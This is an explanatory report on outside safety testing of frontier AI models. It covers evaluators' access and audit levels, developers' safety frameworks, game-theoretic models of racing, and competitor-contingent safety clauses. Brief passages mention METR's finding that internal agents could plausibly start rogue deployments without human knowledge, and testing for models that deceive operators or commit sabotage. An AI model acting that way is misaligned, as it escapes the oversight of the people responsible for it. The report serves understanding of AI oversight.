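# Incentives and strategic behaviour in third-party safety evaluation of AI models

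## Who tests frontier AI models and how the results are used

In third-party safety evaluation, organisations outside AI companies, called evaluators, test AI models and check the companies' safety claims. They mostly evaluate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Evaluators look for ways a model could do serious damage, such as by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or by deceiving the people who run it and acting against their wishes.

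The developers that train frontier AI models do most of the testing themselves. They have more staff and computing power than outside evaluators, and they know their own systems. They also have a product to launch, which is the usual argument for bringing in an outside evaluator. But outside evaluators can only report what a model did under test, and nobody has agreed on what results are good enough. Developers, evaluators and governments therefore act partly on guesses about what the others will accept. The worry is that these guesses will lower safety standards, though they could also keep standards high if developers expect demanding customers or a hostile press.

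### Developers, evaluators and governments

Only a few developers take part in outside testing. In May 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give it access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their terms, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, described the five as every major American frontier developer, which leaves out Meta. Meta does work with the British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing*,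 knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

Participation in third-party testing is voluntary nearly everywhere. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to obtain independent evaluations if they can find a qualified evaluator, but developers can decline to sign, as Meta did.

The private evaluators are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluation of frontier models employs a few hundred people full time, including those at government institutes. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, has between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models, has 15 to 20. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and commercial firms such as Gray Swan test whether users can get a model to break its safety rules. Eight organisations, including METR,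 founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to develop common standards. These evaluators all need developers' goodwill for any access beyond what the public has, and some take money from developers.

Government funding is very uneven. The AI Security Institute, which Britain set up in 2023 under a slightly different name, has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI, in the US, gets $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials have been asked to report informally to the White House. It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and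 Standards for Super Intelligence.

The British institute's large budget does not guarantee it access to models. In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. That month the institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A British minister confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but would not promise that this would last. He told reporters that when you rely on someone else's technology, you have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any ..." (*UK given access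 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested the safety of each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues count among that year's promising developments. A rival developer has skills and computing power that most non-profits lack, and it does not need the other company's fees. But it also has commercial reasons to find fault, or to be lenient in the hope of the same in return, so the exchange is a poor substitute for testing by an evaluator with no competing product.

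### One evaluation, from contract to release

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a single evaluation works and who controls each step.

A third-party evaluation begins with a contract, which the developer and evaluator nearly always negotiate privately. Regulators and the public rarely see its terms on scope, access or the right to publish. METR, for example, evaluated Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026).

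The developer then decides what to give the evaluator. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the software the model needs to use tools, and its updated answers to a questionnaire METR had designed for an earlier exercise. The developer also controls the timing. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, and often have only days to test it.

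Evaluators use their own tests. METR ran its own set of software tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete unaided, and warned that the estimate depended heavily on how METR handled the runs. Developers' decisions still affect the testing. Evaluators complain that developers tightly limit how many queries they can send and change models partway through testing without notice, which can make the earlier results worthless.

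OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of METR's post before publication, as METR disclosed at the top of the post. Developers have good reasons to require this, since evaluators see trade secrets and sometimes details that would help an attacker. But approval power would also let a developer withhold a result it disliked, and readers cannot tell from the published text whether it did.

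METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents inside their own companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the unpublished facts that could appear in public. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but they received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response. However, any company could leave without METR telling anyone, until it had approved the use of its information. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could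 not have made them hard to shut down. METR ran a second exercise between August and October 2026.

Test results usually appear in the developer's system card, a long description of a new model and its risks, and in the evaluator's own report, if there is one. System cards vary widely in what they disclose about outside testing. Google DeepMind often mentions it without naming the testers.

Developers alone decide whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute can neither approve nor ban one, but it passes its findings to the developer, which often acts on them. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. In April 2026, however, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 even though the AI Security Institute had been unable to run the tests that would have verified the model's final configuration, according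 to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards and that its own external testing had confirmed the fix.

### What counts as an audit

People use the words evaluation, verification and audit loosely, but the differences affect what conclusions a result can support. As Brundage and colleagues use the terms, an evaluation measures or describes some property of a model or the company behind it, such as how many of a set of hacking exercises the model completes. Verification establishes whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's report of how much computing power a training run used. In an audit, which may involve both, a third party with access to non-public information systematically checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard.

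Most third-party assessment of frontier AI models today is evaluation rather than auditing. One reason, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that developers seldom make claims specific enough to verify. They write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist, though they count one of METR's reviews among the first audits at their lowest level. In that review, METR examined the method and evidence in Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage. METR read an unredacted version of the report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

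Developers want different things from outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes evaluators who repeat or review the developer's tests, others who attack the model with methods they choose, and others who supply expertise the developer lacks. Someone who designs a biology test because the company has no biologists is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company. The term "external testing" in a system card may refer to any of these roles.

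*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three jobs: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. It compares nine oversight regimes in high-risk industries, but does not measure which of them work. In civil aviation, where failures kill people who had no say in the risk, public bodies are heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body supervises them. Frontier AI differs from both because the developer judges whether the results are good enough to go ahead, even when an outside evaluator has designed the tests and gathered the results.

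### How much an evaluator can see

An evaluator's access limits what it can find, and there are four standard terms for this access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three and covers training data, source code, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions of the model that have not been trained to refuse requests.

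Helpful-only versions of a model, which are trained to answer requests that the ordinary version would refuse, let testers measure its dangerous capabilities more directly. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have given a correct explanation. If it could, someone who later finds a way around the refusal will get that information.

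At the end of 2025, most evaluators had little more than black-box access. A few have since gained more. METR has read raw chains of thought from four developers' internal models, though its published lists of what it received still include no model weights. CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, reported that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The UK AI Security Institute has received non-public tools and details of safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

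Brundage and colleagues use access, time and effort to define four AI Assurance Levels, which express how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. They say their cost figures are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor sees | What can still escape | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Mainly black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
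| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; safety documentation; computing records; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
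| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Only the top level is designed to work even if the company is trying to cheat, and its intended uses include checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

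The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. A sound finding about one model can mislead if the company runs a riskier one internally, or changes the filters and tools around the tested model a week later. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would gain business from these recommendations, so they should be treated with some caution. This is little reason to doubt the paper's description of what each level can miss.

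The forecast for AAL-2 looks about half right. METR's early 2026 exercise covered whole companies rather than single models and had grey-box access, both features of AAL-2. But the assessment window was four weeks, and METR relied heavily on what the companies chose to tell it.

### Safety frameworks and the missing pass mark

If no outsider decides whether a model is safe enough, the nearest thing to a rule is the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR has analysed twelve of these frameworks. They centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights from theft.

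GPT-5.6 is an example. The threshold that matters under OpenAI's framework is "High". In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. It therefore added safeguards for the first two areas, judged that these would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and went ahead with the release.

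The decision depends entirely on what "sufficiently" means, and OpenAI decided that. An evaluator can measure how often a safeguard fails, but there is no agreed failure rate to compare the result with. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for these evaluations do not exist, and Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing one are often implicit. The US government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month. At the end of September, the heads of the largest American companies signed a White House accord in which they accepted audits by an outside firm and, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

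Suppose a developer's safeguards stop all but a few of an evaluator's attacks. The developer has no official threshold to compare this result with, so it looks at what its rivals have released and whether regulators, customers or reporters caused problems for them. The evaluator decides how strongly to word the finding by judging what the developer will let it publish and what readers will find alarming. A government considering an objection has to weigh whether the developer will then share its next model at all.

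## How expectations about others can settle a safety standard

A developer's beliefs about what its rivals, regulators and customers believe or will accept are second-order expectations. These expectations can settle a safety standard by themselves. Two companies with the same evidence about a risk might both test strictly or both test carelessly, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Three theoretical models show how expectations about others could settle a safety standard. Their results are not findings about actual AI companies, and their numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The models differ on whether good expectations are enough to keep a standard high.

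### Strictness that depends on trust

Suppose two developers each choose between strict and lax evaluation. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both are strict and 2 if both are lax. If only one is strict, it gets 0, because it delays its launch while its rival takes the customers. The lax rival gets 3, which is less than it would earn if both were strict and people trusted the industry. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

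Let q be the probability one developer assigns to the other being strict. Being strict then yields 4q on average, while being lax yields 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Strictness is the better choice only if 4q > 2 + q, so q must be above 2/3.

A developer that is 60% confident that its rival will be strict will therefore be lax, even though it would prefer both of them to be strict. If the rival is also 60% confident, it does the same, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both were strict. Each can then point to the other's laxity as proof that it was right to be wary. Even if they know that they both prefer strictness, that doesn't help unless each also believes that the other expects it to be strict, because a rival that expects laxity will be lax.

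Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty that lowers the payoff from laxity by 1.5, whatever the other developer does. The average payoff from laxity is then 0.5 + q, where q is the probability that the other developer is strict, and strictness becomes the better choice once q is above 1/6. The penalty works because a developer now needs very little trust in the other to choose strictness, even though strictness still yields less against a rival that is certain to be lax (0 against 0.5).

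| A developer's own choice | Payoff if the other is strict | Payoff if the other is lax | Strictness pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (in every version) | 4 | 0 | – |
| Lax, assurance game | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Lax, assurance game with penalty | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| Lax, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | never |
| Lax, prisoner's dilemma with penalty | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

The prisoner's dilemma differs from the assurance game only in that a lax developer facing a strict one gets 5 instead of 3. If the rival is strict with probability q, being lax now yields 2 + 3q on average, which is always more than the 4q from being strict. A developer therefore does better by being lax even if it is certain its rival will be strict. Both developers end up lax and get 2 each, however much they trust each other. The same penalty of 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each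 developer does better by being strict if it is more than 50% confident that the other will be.

Both games can produce a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety standard because others have lowered theirs or because it expects them to. Reassuring companies that the others will keep their standards high may be enough to stop this in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

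*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, lists five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. One is trust, which is q in the example. The other four concern the payoffs: a bigger gain when everyone is responsible, a smaller loss for a company that is responsible alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits a responsible rival, and a worse outcome when nobody is responsible. In the assurance game above, changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2.

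Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't routinely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a product is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Safety is even harder to maintain when two developers are closely matched, because each has more to gain from a small increase in speed.

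Developers release model after model, so a company that cuts corners this year has to face its rivals next year. If any laxity in the prisoner's dilemma makes the other developer lax for good, a developer can get 5 now and 2 in every later round by being lax, or 4 in every round by staying strict. Staying strict is then worth it if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. This is why Askell and colleagues think a repeated prisoner's dilemma may look more like a stag hunt. They add that very rapid AI progress would make it more like a single game again, since a company that gets far enough ahead needn't worry about retaliation.

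A developer can also retaliate only if it finds out that the other has broken the agreement. Outside evaluators could matter a great deal here, because they can tell each developer whether the other is keeping the agreement. Askell and colleagues admit that their simple games ignore this problem. Real developers can be more or less responsible, may unintentionally underinvest in safety, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement.

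An evaluation might also build trust before anyone has cheated. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats a company's agreement to an independent audit as a signal of its intentions, and warns that a signal is only useful if it is hard to fake. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is strict, and then learns that the rival has agreed to an audit. If every strict company would agree but only a quarter of lax ones would, the developer's estimate rises to 80%, which is high enough for it to be strict in the assurance game. If three quarters of lax companies would agree as well, the estimate rises only to 57%, and the developer stays lax.

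Papers disagree about which of these games AI developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The answer depends largely on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they describe this as a pessimistic scenario and note that latecomers often do better than pioneers in other markets.

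### One visible company as an anchor

Often, many companies must each pick a level of strictness from a wide range, and none is sure which level is right. A game with two developers and two choices does not cover this situation, so a model based on a beauty contest is more useful. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick, and *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) turned this comparison into a mathematical model.

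Each participant in their model wants to do two things: match the truth, and match what everyone else does. Applied to AI testing, the truth is how strict a developer ought to be given the actual risk. A participant's best choice is

(1 − r) × its estimate of the truth + r × its estimate of the average choice,

where r, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about matching others. An AI developer might have a high r if being stricter than its rivals costs it customers and being laxer gets it blamed.

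Participants have two sources of information. Everybody sees the public signal, and everybody knows that the others see it. Each participant also has a private signal, such as its own unpublished research. Both contain errors. Let a be the precision of the public signal and b the precision of the private one, where higher precision means smaller errors. When all participants choose as well as they can, the weight that each puts on the public signal is

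a / (a + b(1 − r)).

If the two signals are equally precise (a = b = 1), a participant that doesn't care about matching others gives them equal weight. A participant with r = 0.5 gives the public signal a weight of 0.67, and one with r = 0.8 gives it 0.83. The public signal gets the extra weight because it is a better guide to what the others will do, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

This result comes from participants' expectations about what others believe. If the public and private signals are equally precise, a participant's own estimate of the truth gives them equal weight. Its estimate of the others' average belief gives the public signal three quarters of the weight, because it knows they have all seen that signal but can only guess at their private ones. Its estimate of what they think others believe gives the public signal seven eighths. Each further level of expectations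 gives less weight to the participant's private signal, which comes from its own research.

Now suppose the public signal is the published standard of the most visible AI developer. On a scale from 0 to 100, this leader's standard is 40, and a smaller company's own research points to 80. The smaller company chooses 60 if it doesn't care about matching others, but 47 if r = 0.8. If instead the leader's standard is 80 and the smaller company's research points to 40, the same concern for matching others raises its choice from 60 to 73. One conspicuous company can therefore keep a whole industry's standard low or high.

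An error in the leader's standard can also spread across the industry because everyone relies on it, whereas errors in private research differ between companies and partly cancel out.

According to the model, it is usually better for leaders to speak publicly than to keep quiet. With equally precise signals and r at 0.8, the average squared error in participants' choices is 1 without the public signal and 0.72 with it. (With the signal, it would be 0.5 if nobody cared about matching.) A more precise public signal can do harm only if private information is at least eight times as precise. If private information is ten times as precise, introducing the public signal raises the average squared error from 0.10 to 0.16. The economist Lars Svensson replied to Morris and Shin in *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*.

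Nobody knows whether AI developers are past that point. A company should learn far more about its own model from testing it than from a rival's policy document, particularly if the rival picked its numbers without much evidence. But the company may know very little about how strict its testing needs to be, and a rival's published reasoning could be a real help with that.

The model also leaves out the leader's motives. It assumes many participants, none big enough to move the average, and a public signal that can be wrong but isn't biased. Frontier AI has only a few large companies, and the leader knows that the others are watching when it writes its standard. It might choose a low standard to save money, confident that the others will lower theirs too. Or it might choose a high standard that it can already meet but its rivals can't.

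### Races in which the reckless get copied

In the first two models, companies think about one another's beliefs. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), they simply copy whichever companies are doing well. Companies race through a series of development steps to win a large prize. A company that skips safety moves s times as fast as a careful one, but it avoids disaster only with probability p, and otherwise loses everything it has won. If the race is short and the prize is huge, whatever the companies earn along the way hardly matters.

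Two careful teams share the prize. Two reckless teams share it s times sooner, but keep it only with probability p. If a reckless team races a careful one, the reckless team takes the whole prize with probability p and the careful team gets nothing. The table gives each team's average payoff per step, in units of the prize's value divided by the number of steps a careful team takes to finish.

| Pairing | Payoff per step | With s = 1.5 and p = 0.4 |
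|---|---|---|
| Careful against careful | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Reckless against reckless | ps/2 | 0.3 |
| Reckless against careful | ps | 0.6 |
| Careful against reckless | 0 | 0 |

Players do better when everyone is careful than when everyone is reckless if 1/2 is more than ps/2, that is, if p is below 1/s. But imitation in this model favours whichever strategy does better against an even mix of careful and reckless opponents. A careful player earns a total of 1/2 + 0 from one opponent of each kind, and a reckless player earns ps + ps/2. Carefulness therefore spreads only if 1/2 is more than 3ps/2, that is, if p is below 1/(3s).

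Han and colleagues call the gap between these two limits, with p between 1/(3s) and 1/s, the dilemma zone. Inside it the teams would be better off if all of them were careful, but imitation makes them reckless. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from p = 0.22 to p = 0.67. At p = 0.4, a reckless team has a 60% chance of disaster and still earns more than a careful opponent. Its success gets copied until everyone is reckless and earning 0.3 instead of 0.5. (Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, which adds private regulators to the race, print both inequalities the wrong way round. The payoffs and the original paper agree on the direction given here.)

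The dilemma zone contains both games that Askell and colleagues discuss. When s is 1.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if p is above 1/3 and an assurance game if p is between 0.22 and 0.33. Staying safe in the assurance game takes a lot of trust. At p = 0.3, a team should be careful only if it is at least 82% sure that its opponent will be. Companies that trusted each other that much could stay safe, but companies that just copy the winner won't.

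Extra competitors make carefulness much harder to sustain. With s still at 1.5, imitation selects carefulness only if the risk of disaster from recklessness is above 78% with two teams, or above 94% with five. Having more teams makes it more likely that at least one of them is reckless and wins.

Han and colleagues include teams that start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. This doesn't help much in a short race, because the reckless team gets ahead in the first step and stays there.

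In the model, a reckless team that gets caught loses only its income for that step. In a short race for a huge prize, that loss is so small that catching the team changes almost nothing. An evaluator that can expose a developer but can't delay its release would have similarly little effect, unless exposure drove away customers or brought in a regulator. Detection matters much more when the prize is a long way off and companies depend on their income in the meantime. Careful teams then tend to do well, and Han and colleagues even find cases where less monitoring would be better, because it would allow more low-risk innovation.

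That last result depends on the model's definition of "social welfare" as the average payoff of the companies in the race, which excludes harm to anyone else. If a disaster also hurts the public, society will want safety at lower levels of risk than the formula gives, and the range in which companies are too reckless gets wider.

Fear of a catastrophe that would hit everyone does little to slow a race either. In Han and colleagues' model, the limits of the dilemma zone for short races stayed the same even when a reckless team's disaster also destroyed its careful opponent's winnings, because a careful team that was going to lose the race had no winnings to destroy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that if all the racers would suffer equally, the catastrophe cancels out when each compares moving first with letting a rival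 do so, which leaves the fear of coming second to drive the decision.

### How much rivals should know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already shown how competition might reduce safety even when teams do not imitate each other. Each team in their model chooses how much safety to give up, knowing that the others face the same choice. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

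A team that cuts its safety a little is slightly more likely to win, but winning is then worth less to it. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of m/(en), or at full safety if m/(en) is above 1. Here n is the number of teams, m measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and e is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

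When enmity (e) and m are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams choose full safety, but five still run a 60% risk. This suggests that it is better to have fewer and friendlier competitors, though that is hard to arrange.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two teams learn how capable they are, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This is a concern for evaluators, because much of their work is measuring and publishing capabilities. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, weakens this concern. It finds that teams race harder when they discover they are close together and relax when they discover they are far apart. If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, making capabilities public is more dangerous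 than letting each team know only its own. Otherwise, making them public is safer.

Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a slowdown in September 2026 under the name "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of the world's readiness for them. In its pacing arrangement, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance past the safe level, then waits for either the safe level or its rival to catch up. If the firms are tied, both wait, unless they are already so far past the safe level that both race.

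If each firm expects the other to press on, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. An evaluator that reveals how far each company has got might therefore help to sustain a truce, but it could also speed up a close race, so it would need to know which situation it faced.

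### Telling the models apart

Some evidence comes from experiments in which people play these games. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

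For a short race with a huge prize, the formula of Han and colleagues puts a 60% risk inside the dilemma zone and a 90% risk above it, where safe behaviour should prevail. But players in the experiment made unsafe choices about equally often at both risk levels, and their general taste for risk didn't predict those choices either. The experiment's races didn't exactly match the model's, so this doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that people don't respond to risk as neatly as the formula requires.

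The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were around 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, at least when the race was level. Players were more inclined to take risks when behind and less inclined when ahead. This looks more like an assurance game than a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent's behaviour shouldn't affect a player's choice. But the researchers only looked for these patterns after their planned comparisons had failed, and the players were individuals in a short experiment, not companies with boards and lawyers. Fernández Domingos and Han then built a revised imitation model, with strategies that react to the opponent's last move. It reproduced the main pattern, though it fitted best when they assumed a lot of random behaviour.

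Using AI models to play the companies does not easily solve the problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models followed more extreme policies than human players in the same race.

The event that would show most clearly which model fits actual developers is a large company changing its testing for a reason unrelated to risk, such as a new chief executive. Suppose it becomes stricter, and everyone can see that the change is real. In an assurance game, rivals that held back out of distrust should follow. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they should stay lax and enjoy the advantage. In Morris and Shin's model, they should all move part of the way towards the new standard, as they should if the company had become laxer. If companies imitate success, they will wait to see whether the stricter company loses customers.

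It would also help to know which companies developers copy. A famous company that is losing money should still influence the others if they are looking for a common reference point, but it should have little influence if they copy commercially successful ones.

A temporary penalty would be another good test of which game developers are in. Suppose a government fines lax developers for a few years, until all of them have become strict, and then stops. In the assurance game, they should stay strict because each is now confident that the others will. In the prisoner's dilemma, they should become lax again almost at once, unless fear of retaliation keeps them strict. A government could therefore set a lasting standard with a short period of enforcement in the assurance game, but would have to keep enforcing it indefinitely in the prisoner's dilemma.

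Similar standards across the industry are weak evidence that developers are responding to each other. Developers may all tighten their testing in the same month because they have read the same alarming result about biological weapons. They may also publish similar policies but apply them very differently. Telling these cases apart requires seeing how strictly each company tests its models, and few outside evaluators have had that access. Rivals rarely have it either, so a developer that thinks it is responding to a competitor's testing may be responding only to what the competitor has published.

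## Safety commitments that depend on competitors

Several developers' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones. In the policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found this reasoning, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

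In the assurance game, a developer is strict only if it trusts its rival to be strict too. These clauses put a similar condition in writing, so a developer's promise to the public depends partly on what it believes about other companies.

### Choosing a baseline

The clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can reliably quantify a model's absolute risk. It is easier to measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

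The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that, with a new model's help, 32% of novices can complete a simulated step in making a biological weapon. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed with the baseline tools | Increase from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 10% | 22 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 12% | 20 points |
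| The company's previous model | 28% | 4 points |
| A competitor's current model | 30% | 2 points |

The company could truthfully report that its model more than triples a novice's chances, or that it hardly changes them.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but usually to stop safety from getting worse. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they find is virus research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

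Some AI companies measure capabilities against fixed baselines, which don't change if the rest of the industry becomes more reckless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both companies consider competitors later, when deciding what to do about a dangerous capability they have found.

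### How the clauses developed

Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add only a little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

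The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The first version, from December 2023, had no such clause.

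Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. The clause could allow this at most, and only if OpenAI met all the conditions.

Competitors can also affect the outcome under the same framework in a less conspicuous way. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The conditions in the competitor clause don't apply to this ordinary review. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the comparison.

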